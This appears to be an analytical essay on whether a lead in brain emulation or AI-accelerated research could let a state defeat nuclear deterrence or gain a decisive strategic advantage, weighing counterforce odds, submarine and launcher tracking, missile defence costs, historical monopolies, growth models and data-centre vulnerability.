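Warning systems let a state fire its missiles before an attack arrives. The US Department of Defense thinks China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour, which would leave China's leaders roughly 26 minutes to decide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a submarine could fire on a low path and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes, leaving them about six minutes to decide.

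### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose an attack has a chance $p$ of destroying each of $n$ targets, and that one failure makes no other failure more likely. Then

$$\text{expected survivors} = n(1-p), \qquad P(\text{none survive}) = p^n .$$

If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 targets, three survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 5 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the attacker would need a 99.983 percent chance against each target, or at most about one failure in 5,800.

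A figure of 99 percent is realistic against silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better guidance has made arsenals much more vulnerable than in the Cold War. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), which summarises their work, puts the chance that one submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017. If misses are independent, two warheads with a 90 percent chance each would have a 99 percent chance of destroying the silo, and three would have a 99.9 percent chance.

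Planners used to send no more than two warheads at each silo, because the first explosion could ruin those that followed. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) thinks greater accuracy has largely removed that limit. Sending three warheads at each of 300 silos would take 900, and the United States has about 1,370 on its ballistic missiles. In theory, such an attack would have a 74 percent chance of destroying every silo. Lieber and Press are right that silos alone no longer guarantee a second strike, unless the missiles in them are launched before the warheads arrive.

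Real failures are often shared, though. A fault in one fuze may be in every fuze of that type. The table uses illustrative probabilities to show how shared faults change the original case of 300 targets at 99 percent.

| What can go wrong | Average number still able to fire | Chance that none can |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses only | 3 | 5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance that a fault in the attack spares half the targets | 18 | 4% |
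| The same, plus a 10% chance that a fault in the defence stops every survivor from firing | 2.7 | 14% |
| No independent misses, but a 1% chance that the whole attack fails | 3 | 99% |

The first and last rows have the same average but very different odds of complete success. In the last row, the attack almost always works, but when it fails, all 300 missiles survive. Shared faults might be more likely if the planners are emulations copied from the same few people.

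### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-pitched sound travels far under water, and the sea bends and scatters it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided because neither heard the other.

Covering the ocean with listening drones would take an enormous number of them. If a drone can detect a submarine within $r$ kilometres, covering an area $A$ takes at least $A/(\pi r^2)$ drones. For illustration, 50 million square kilometres would need about 160,000 drones with a detection range of 10 kilometres, or 4 million with a range of 2 kilometres. If engineers made submarines quiet enough to halve the detection range, the searcher would need four times as many drones.

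Pimpale proposes searching from space instead. Under some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In clear weather, satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found.

Light fades quickly in water, however. If a pulse kept 37 percent of its strength over every 25 metres, an illustrative figure for clear water, it would be about nine million times weaker after travelling 200 metres down and back. If the submarine dived another 50 metres, the returning pulse would be a further 55 times weaker. The submarine could also shrink its wake by slowing down.

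A cheaper method is to wait outside the ports and follow each submarine as it leaves. Russia and China have only 19 missile submarines between them. Press writes that the United States did this during parts of the Cold War, trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its fleet was. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a country's safest weapons can become its most vulnerable without any sign of the change.

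Emulated researchers might help most with finding submarines, because they could improve the analysis of recordings that a navy already has. This would need no new factory, and a rival might never learn of it. The defender could still respond cheaply by escorting its submarines through home waters, sweeping those waters for drones, and playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for at least 20 years. If Schons is right that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, those 20 years would end at about that time.

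### Tracking mobile launchers

A truck-mounted missile launcher is easier to find from space than a submarine, but it may have moved by the time a warhead arrives. If it travels at speed $v$ for a time $t$ after the attacker last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of up to $\pi (vt)^2$. At 60 kilometres an hour, that is about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes and 2,800 after half an hour. Assuming, again for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 4 warheads to cover the smaller area and 36 to cover the larger. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the number needed. Roads, rivers and mountains would shrink the area, and a launcher that stayed parked would not escape.

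An American attack on China with two warheads for each of 343 silos and four for each of 132 mobile launchers would take about 1,200 warheads, just within the number the United States has on its ballistic missiles. With 36 per launcher, the total would be over 5,400, more than the whole American stockpile. Four per launcher is enough only if the missiles arrive in ten minutes, so every launcher would have to be within reach of a nearby submarine. The smaller attack would also leave the United States almost nothing to deter Russia with.

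Sending new coordinates to warheads in flight would solve much of this problem. American nuclear missiles do not accept such updates, because an enemy could exploit the radio link. One expert told Press that if enemy weapons accepted updates in flight, "we'd be in there in a minute".

Research could speed up the search for mobile missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train software to recognise them. Early emulations would be too expensive to use for looking through images, but they might improve the software that does. The Belfer Center contrasts today, when a wide range of sensors is available, with the 1991 Gulf War, when American and allied forces struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles.

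The defender can respond with much simpler measures, most of which do not require emulated engineers. It can hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, move them under cloud, or build decoys. With nine convincing decoys for each of China's 132 mobile launchers, an attacker would have 1,320 possible targets. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers while the attacker could not see them.

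### Shooting down what survives

Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into three phases. The engines burn for about three minutes, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and it then falls through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds. Decoys are cheap during the coasting phase because, with no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. While the engines burn, the missile is bright and still in one piece, but an interceptor has only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*.

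Only interceptors already in orbit could get close enough in time to hit missiles launched from most of Russia and China. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea of orbiting interceptors to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s for swarms of small satellites that would each find and hit missiles without outside help. The Trump administration's proposed missile shield, Golden Dome, revives the idea.

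Space-based missile defense requires many satellites because each one spends most of its orbit out of range of the missiles it is meant to stop. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that engaging just ten missiles launched at almost the same time would take 7,800 satellites. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* gives a price of $22 million per satellite. Each lasts five years, so the operator would have to launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year. Over 20 years, this layer of the defense would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles.

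Pimpale thinks cheaper research could reverse those economics, arguing that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s and make it cheaper to stop a missile than to build one. The evidence Pimpale gives supports a smaller saving. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies, so making both free would cut costs by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper because a device that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

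Even after a tenfold saving, the shield would cost $7.2 billion per missile engaged. If, for illustration, a rival could add a missile and its silo for $200 million, adding a missile would still be 36 times cheaper than engaging one. The rival could also make its missiles burn faster. If that left an interceptor 100 seconds instead of 150, it could reach only two-thirds as far, and the shield would need more than twice as many satellites. Early emulations would also cost too much to make design work cheaper.

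General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects estimates like the CBO's. He complained that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he also told Congress that the programme would not put these interceptors into production unless it could do so affordably (Defense One, 2026).

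Missile defence is much more useful after a first strike, when few missiles are left. Suppose a first strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 targets, every survivor fires one missile, and the shield has an 80 percent chance of stopping each missile. The shield then raises the chance that nothing gets through from 5 percent to 55 percent. Press worries about this combination of a first strike and missile defence, and also points to new naval radars about 35 times as sensitive as the old ones. But if the survivor is a Russian submarine with 16 missiles, the same shield has only a 3 percent chance of stopping them all, and a shield built for ten missiles might not engage the rest.

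A rival could also attack in ways the shield doesn't cover. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port. The rival would have years to prepare, because it could watch the satellites going up.

### Cutting the link between leaders and weapons

An attacker might leave some weapons intact but stop the order to fire from reaching them. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Better sensors would make mobile command posts easier to find, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* describes command systems as especially vulnerable to improvements in accuracy and sensing. Research would do little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which is hard to reach even if its location is known.

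Emulated hackers might do more, though isolated networks would slow them. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way to attack command systems and the hardest to assess. It could delay an order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt submarines and missile trucks. But an intruder has to stay hidden until the day of the attack, and a defender who finds one may conclude that war has begun.

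Some states have also arranged to retaliate without a working government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain seems to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. A worried government can give its officers similar authority at very little expense, although this makes an accidental launch more likely.

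### An attack that nobody can rehearse

All these operations would have to succeed within minutes of each other, the first time anyone tried them together. This is the main reason Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any leader could become certain enough to attack. A navy can practise following submarines, as the United States did for decades, but it can't practise sinking them all while other forces destroy the silos and blind the radars. Hackers can't test their software on a real nuclear command network either, because the test could look like the start of an attack.

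The attacker would need many trials to be nearly certain of success. If $n$ trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. To establish a rate below one in 5,800, the attacker would need about 17,500 trials without a failure, against targets that behaved as they would in war. Emulated officers could run that many simulations, but the simulations would include only the decoys and procedures their designers knew about.

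Lalwani imagines a president who is told that an AI system has found every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and then risk the country on it. Emulated analysts might be easier to question than an AI model, but they would have no better way to prove that no weapon had been missed.

### Weapons nobody has foreseen

A much larger lead might produce a weapon that makes these calculations irrelevant. Shulman and Armstrong relied on a gap of many technological generations. A defender that far behind can't prepare for weapons it can't imagine, just as nobody in 1900 could have listed the weapons of 1945.

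The argument justifies giving some probability to faster research defeating nuclear deterrence, but it is too weak to base a plan on. Weapons that work in a new way need the most testing, and the wartime programmes were far slower than the twentyfold pace in Shulman and Armstrong's illustration. The new weapon would also have to reach every target, or stop every missile, on its first use.

The blogger pimpale, in an article on AI and deterrence, expects the first decisive weapon to be one that people have already predicted, because those are the easiest to build. The article's example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before they existed. This is one successful prediction chosen in hindsight from many failures, and Wells did not know how such a bomb would work. No government could have used the novel to prepare a defence.

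A new sensor seems more likely than a wholly new weapon. According to Press, even sceptics expect fairly mature quantum sensors, which might help find submarines, within about a decade. The closest precedent is again the tracking of Soviet submarines, a real and largely secret advance. In Winter-Levy's judgement, it never came close to letting the United States disarm the Soviet Union.

### What partial success would be worth

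The odds are much better for a leader who will accept some losses. In the basic case, with 300 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance that no weapon survives is 5 percent, but the chance that five or fewer survive is 92 percent. A ruthless leader might consider that a victory if each surviving weapon carried one warhead.

Strategists disagree about whether such an outcome is worth pursuing. Many academics think it would make little difference, because even a tenth of Russia's deployed warheads, about 180, would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. Supporters add that an enemy who believes the United States could limit the damage will take its threats more seriously. This credibility seems the most realistic benefit of a research lead, since it could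 strengthen a government's bargaining position in a crisis without any attack.

The 92 percent figure is fragile, however. If there were a 10 percent chance that a shared fault spared half the targets, the attacker would have a 10 percent chance of facing about 150 weapons. Counting targets can also badly understate the danger, because one surviving American submarine would normally carry 80 to 100 warheads, by Kristensen and Korda's figures.

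Greater accuracy might make leaders more willing to attack, because it lets them use smaller warheads. The radius a warhead destroys grows with the cube root of its power, so halving the average miss allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Pimpale suggests that a disarming attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But smaller warheads are less effective against missiles on trucks than against missiles in silos. A blast with one-eighth of the power covers a quarter of the area, so the attacker needs four times as many warheads to catch a moving launcher.

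Faster research would matter most against small arsenals. If a country kept its weapons in 30 places, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would destroy them all 74 percent of the time. Pakistan stores its warheads away from their launchers, which may reduce the number of places an attacker has to hit. But a decisive strategic advantage has to hold against all rivals at once. If Russia and China each had 300 targets, the same attacker's chance of destroying all 600 would be about one in 400.

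## How long a lead would be enough?

A state would probably need to be about a decade ahead in emulation to open the kind of technological gap that let industrial powers overrun other countries. Writers on the subject discuss leads of a few months to about four years. Building and testing still take time, so a four-year lead would be worth perhaps 11 to 16 years of ordinary progress. A shorter lead might be enough if it helped the state pull further ahead, but early emulations look too expensive for that.

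### How far ahead could the first project get?

Hanson and Yudkowsky record that in 2008 Hanson estimated a lead of little more than a year, based on how he expected the race to be funded. He doubted that anyone would pay for a trillion-dollar attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, but expected dozens of groups to try once the cost fell below a billion. Most would fail within ten years. When one succeeded, investors would pour money into the others. Those groups would lose much time only if the winner's method was very different from theirs, and Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain.

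Hanson also doubted that being first to understand something gives a team much power, citing the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating the industry. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small improvements that good tools need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A secret emulation project would have no such community, though with enough emulations it might create its own.

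Money could produce a longer lead than Hanson expected. Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008) suggests that the first emulation might run on hardware worth billions of dollars, and that many groups would accept a large loss for the prestige of being first. Suppose that hardware is the last thing missing and that its price halves every $D$ years. A project willing to pay $k$ times as much as its nearest rival can then start

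$$D \log_2 k$$

years earlier. If the price halves every two years, paying twice as much buys two years, and paying ten times as much buys 6.6 years. But a rival that heard of the success could raise its own budget the next day, so a lead of this kind would last only as long as the secret.

Shulman thought a government could keep such a secret. Armed forces have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the aim. In Shulman's view, the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, and it kept its work from Germany more successfully. A project staffed by copies of a few loyal people would have fewer potential spies. Hanson replied that twins fight and that ideological movements split into factions.

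In a separate online exchange, Shulman pointed out that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and argued that a four-year delay would be very long for emulation. Emulated researchers could use that time to improve emulations, and by the end rivals might be unable to catch up.

Hanson's figure of one year seems too short if the nearest rival has not built its scanners. Scanning one human brain would take about a year on 16,000 microscopes, so a rival that knew exactly what to do but had no microscopes would be well over a year behind. But if the rival could steal the finished emulation, one year would be much too long.

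### How large a gap would be decisive?

Bostrom compares the lead with the time a project needs to go from its first success to overwhelming ability. According to KatjaGrace's summary, he found that leading projects in history were typically a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead finishes before its rival begins if the change takes weeks, but the two go through almost all of it together if it takes twenty years. When progress keeps accelerating, a rival that has already started may still be far behind when the leader finishes.

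In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies rarely let a small group overpower everyone else, because the rest of the world does more research and soon overtakes it. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. This is a strong argument against a company taking over, but a much weaker one against a large state doing so, since a country with a quarter of the world's output would need to become only three times as productive to match all the others combined.

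Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to put a number on the gap. The method borrows Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points. A 400-point gap gives 91 percent. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the same gap would open up in 3 to 0.3 years.

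Kokotajlo admits he is not a historian, and the evidence is mostly about weapons rather than conquest. One example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years, and by then Britain had built only a handful more. Britain was clearly ahead, but it had too few of the new ships for too short a time to gain much from them. The new design had also made most of Britain's own fleet obsolete.

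A 30-year lead may no longer be enough against a nuclear power. The United States of 2026 is 30 years ahead of the Russia of 1996, but its few dozen long-range interceptors could not stop the thousands of warheads Russia had then. Thirty years is therefore probably a low estimate of the lead needed against a nuclear rival, though it may be more than is needed against a country without nuclear weapons.

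### What a year's lead is worth

To compare these figures, the calendar lead (the time between the leader's first useful emulations and its rival's) has to be converted into an effective lead, the amount of ordinary progress the leader makes in that time. Let $L$ be the calendar lead in years, $p$ the physical share of an ordinary weapons programme, and $s$ the speedup in thinking. Let $f$ be the factor by which simulation or automation shortens the physical work. Then

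$$\text{effective lead} = \frac{L}{p/f + (1-p)/s}.$$

The ten-year programme in the earlier example includthree years of physical work. If thinking becomes ten times faster and the physical work takes as long as before, progress is 2.7 times as fast, so a one-year lead yields 2.7 years of ordinary progress. Even if thinking took no time, the lead would yield only 3.3 years. The table shows what a one-year lead yields under other illustrative assumptions.

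| Physical work left in the programme | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (no change) | 2.3 years | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 years (simulation replaces half of it) | 3.4 years | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
| 9 months (automated factories halve the rest) | 4.7 years | 6.9 years | 13 years |
| 3.6 months (nearly everything is simulated or automated) | 5.9 years | 10 years | 33 years |

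For one year to be worth 30, physical work could take no more than about four months (3 percent) of the original ten years, and thinking would have to take almost no time. Missile and submarine development is far from meeting that condition. Software development might meet it, since the AI agents that translated Bun worked about 33 times as fast as a human team would have.

At 2.7 times the ordinary pace, Hanson's one year is equivalent to 2.7 years of ordinary progress, and Shulman's four years to 11. Judging by the wartime programmes, all-out effort and unlimited fast thinkers together might speed up a programme by a factor of four at most, which would make Shulman's four years equivalent to 16. To get 30 years ahead of where it started, a state would need a calendar lead of 7.5 years at four times the ordinary pace, or 11 years at 2.7 times.

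The first emulations would help far less. Adding fifty of them to a programme with 5,000 engineers would speed up its thinking by 5 to 12 percent, so a one-year lead would gain the programme between two weeks and a month.

The rival also keeps working. If the two states start level and the leader makes 2.7 years of progress in a year, the rival makes one year of progress without emulations and ends up 1.7 years behind. The rival then gets its own emulations and speeds up too, so the gap stops growing unless the leader's emulations have kept improving in the meantime.

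A rival that starts late and then accelerates leaves the leader surprisingly little time as the only owner of each new weapon. If $S$ is the pace of a programme with emulations, compared with an ordinary one, that time is

$$L\left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right).$$

In the example, the leader finishes the ten-year programme in 3.7 years. The rival spends a year at the ordinary pace, does the rest 2.7 times as fast, and finishes about seven and a half months after the leader. Unless the rival is slower for some other reason, the leader can't have the weapon to itself for longer than its calendar lead, however fast the emulations think. A factory that starts at 40 missiles a year and doubles its rate annually would make about 32 in those seven and a half months. The leader would have to win with those missiles or keep its advantage through several generations of weapons.

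### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest we have to a historical test, because the bomb was far more powerful than any weapon the Soviet Union had and the lead lasted just over four years.

For most of that time, the United States had very few bombs. It had about two at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In mid-1948, none was assembled. Each weighed about 4.5 tonnes, and 39 people needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from a single unit in New Mexico. When General Curtis LeMay tested the bomber force in January 1949 with a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, no crew completed the mission as planned.

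American planners did not think these bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. Assuming the bombers got through, the committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought Soviet troops could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

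The monopoly brought little bargaining power either. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

The United States did not use its lead partly because it had sent most of its armed forces home. The number of people in uniform fell from about 12 million in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947, too few to occupy the Soviet Union or hold Western Europe. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government was unwilling to kill millions of people unless it was attacked first. It also thought it had more time. General Groves had expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA still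 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for one.

One reading of the case is that the United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon of its time, was not decisive because the country never had the means to defeat one as large as the Soviet Union. The stockpile, the bombers and the Harmon committee's findings all support this reading.

The other reading is that the United States could have had the advantage but chose not to take it. In July 1945 Groves expected to produce seven bombs in December alone. At that rate, the country would have had more than 300 by the time of the Soviet test, and it might have threatened to use them to stop the Soviet programme. The stockpile did grow quickly once the government made it a priority, to 299 in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. If the Soviet test had come when the CIA expected, the United States would have had about a thousand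 bombs before the Soviet Union had any.

The evidence for 1949 better supports the first reading, but the second shows how close the result may have been. A four-year lead was not enough at the pace the United States chose, though an eight-year lead might have been. Like the United States, a state with a lead in emulation would have to pay for the factories and bombers before it knew how long its lead would last.

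### What shortens or lengthens a lead

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the 2019 argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the original confused a lead in unpublished discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes ten a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 100 a year and needs less than four months. The leader still has its 30 discoveries, but they are still worth only three years of progress at the old pace.

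The review compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway one after the other. If the first car starts three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed, although the distance between them has grown. The same is true of the projects if each makes all its own discoveries. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks.

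The correction weakens the case for emulation less than it weakens the case Kokotajlo had in mind. At first only the leader would have emulations, so its rivals would not speed up too, and the gap would grow as the effective-lead formula assumes. The problem begins when rivals get emulations or when the leader's discoveries reach them.

Discoveries get out when people sell, leak or steal them. Kokotajlo notes that Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out drawings and expertise. A weapons programme is easier to guard than a whole economy. Hanson thought a company would find the income from selling emulated labour too tempting to resist, even at the risk of leaks. A government that took over the project could resist more easily, but it would have to fund the secret programme from taxes.

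Theft would be especially damaging to a lead based on faster thinking, because a spy steals the result of the thinking. In the ten-year example, the leader finishes its design in about eight months and spends three more years building and testing. A rival with no emulations could steal the design on the day it was finished, do its own three years of physical work, and have the weapon at the same time as the leader. In practice, the rival's spies would have to keep sending updates, because designs change during testing.

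A rival that steals a design still has to do all the physical work. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test. The test still came four years later, in large part because the Soviet Union had little uranium and had to build reactors. Britain also took years to build a bomb, even though it knew that one would work.

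Stealing an emulation would save far more, including the year of scanning and all the work on learning rules. Bostrom thought a project closely monitoring a rival might still need months to change its approach. One reader in KatjaGrace's reading group objected that a project with access to the rival's code could simply run it. The objection is stronger for emulation, since the stolen program would be a trained expert who already knew the leader's work. Copying the file would take about a month over an ordinary fast connection, and the thieves would need tens of thousands of chips to run it. They would also have to persuade or force the emulated person to work for them, which could be the hardest part if the leader had chosen that person for loyalty.

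Rivals could also pool their efforts. Suppose three equal rivals without emulations combined their researchers on the ten-year programme. With severe duplication ($\lambda = 0.5$), they would do the thinking 1.7 times as fast as one rival alone, and the programme would take seven years. With no duplication it would take 5.3 years, still longer than the leader's 3.7. They would gain more by pooling their chips and microscopes to make their own emulation.

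Kokotajlo expects coalitions to find sharing research harder than trading, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. A large coalition would also be easier to spy on than a single project. But the Manhattan Project drew on British and Canadian scientists, so allies who feel threatened enough can share secret research.

A leader can lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals down or attracting their best people. The simplest way would probably be to control the supply of chips and scanning equipment. A rival that had stolen everything else would still have to make or buy thousands of microscopes to scan its own experts, and a government that controlled the few companies able to build them might delay it by years.

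### Could a short lead grow by itself?

A lead could become decisive without a secret weapons programme if the leading economy simply outgrew all the others. The research group Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers this for advanced AI. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. If machines can do all the work, however, more output pays for more workers, and the larger economy may grow faster. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

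$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting output and $k$ is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output, another has 40 percent, and they do not trade. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it has 86 percent of the total. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 percent.

The argument works only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that to about 70 percent if the gain resembled Britain's in the Industrial Revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half.

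Forethought thinks the strongest objection is that countries behind the frontier can copy what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the leading country, so its companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build the new machines, which would then be located abroad. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth for a time. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

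A reply in the online discussion of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying would be too slow to help a rival. Ideas would still spread through spies, leaks and trade at an ordinary human pace, even if the leader progressed a hundred times faster than normal. This is plausible for skills that people learn by working together, but less convincing for designs, which a hacker can copy in minutes and the rival could use AI to study.

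Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tests when early leads fade and when they grow. The study, for the American think tank RAND, models two blocs competing in advanced AI and gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. It follows the gap in technology, $x$, the gap in how widely each bloc uses AI, $z$, and the gap in hardware. Without the head start and the hardware limits, the central equations are

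$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z .$$

Here $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are usually negative and measure how quickly copying and catch-up close each gap. The constant $\beta$ measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and $\rho$ how much better technology leads to wider use. When both gaps would close if left alone, the lead still grows if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z ,$$

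that is, if learning and wider use reinforce each other faster than rivals can catch up.

Sytsma works through several illustrative cases, each starting with a six-month lead. In one, $\beta$ is 0.05, $\rho$ is 0.1 and both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year. The product $\beta\rho$ is 0.005, well below the threshold of 0.0625, and the blocs return to parity. In another, $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9 and the gaps close at 0.2 a year. The product is 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.04, and the leader pulls far ahead within 20 years. In a third, the gap persists but stays limited.

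The strength of the feedback can matter more than a few extra months of lead. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small. But nobody has measured $\beta$ or $\rho$ for advanced AI, and Sytsma tries every value from 0 to 1. The simulations show that a short lead could become permanent, but not how likely that is.

The model also depends on the assumptions that AI can replace any worker and that a bloc with better technology will use more of it. Early emulations would not fit these assumptions because, at $350 million a year each, even much better ones would replace hardly any workers. $\rho$ would therefore be close to zero, and the feedback between learning and wider use would barely start. The lead would then fade as rivals caught up, unless emulated researchers could improve emulations faster than rivals could copy the improvements.

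## How easily could emulation data centres be disabled?

A rival could also cut a lead short by disabling the computers that run the emulations. Iranian drones disabled ordinary cloud data centres in March 2026, and six months later the owner gave up trying to restore some of them. The emulations would be much harder to destroy, because a copy stored elsewhere would preserve the person and their knowledge. How soon that copy could resume work depends mostly on how many other suitable chips the leading state has.

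### Why the computers sit in a few places

An early emulation's 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 44,000 without pruning, would have to be close together to exchange signals in time. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power to run them. At that efficiency, one emulation would draw 17 megawatts, or 37 without pruning. Cooling and other equipment would add 20 to 50 percent.

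The table shows the five largest sites by computing capacity, all of them American, and one of China's largest for comparison. Epoch AI measures chips by how fast they do AI arithmetic, but an emulation is limited by memory, so the last two columns are rough.

| Site | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations at 44,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 73 | 33 |
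| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 50 | 23 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 40 | 18 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 | 38 | 17 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 | 38 | 17 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 4 | 1 |

The five American sites have 28 percent of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing added since 2022 has gone to the United States. These figures imply that the five sites hold about 18 percent of American AI computing, though the share could be from 12 to 31 percent.

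A workforce of emulations could be far more concentrated than that. If a state gave the project 1 percent of a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, all fifty of its emulations would fit in Colossus 2. But the state could also spread them across several sites. AI companies build gigawatt sites partly to train single models on huge numbers of chips, while an emulation needs only its own 20,000 to 44,000 chips in one place.

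### What could stop a site

The attack of 1 March damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another exploded close to one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to The Stack. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre owners, considers the attack the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

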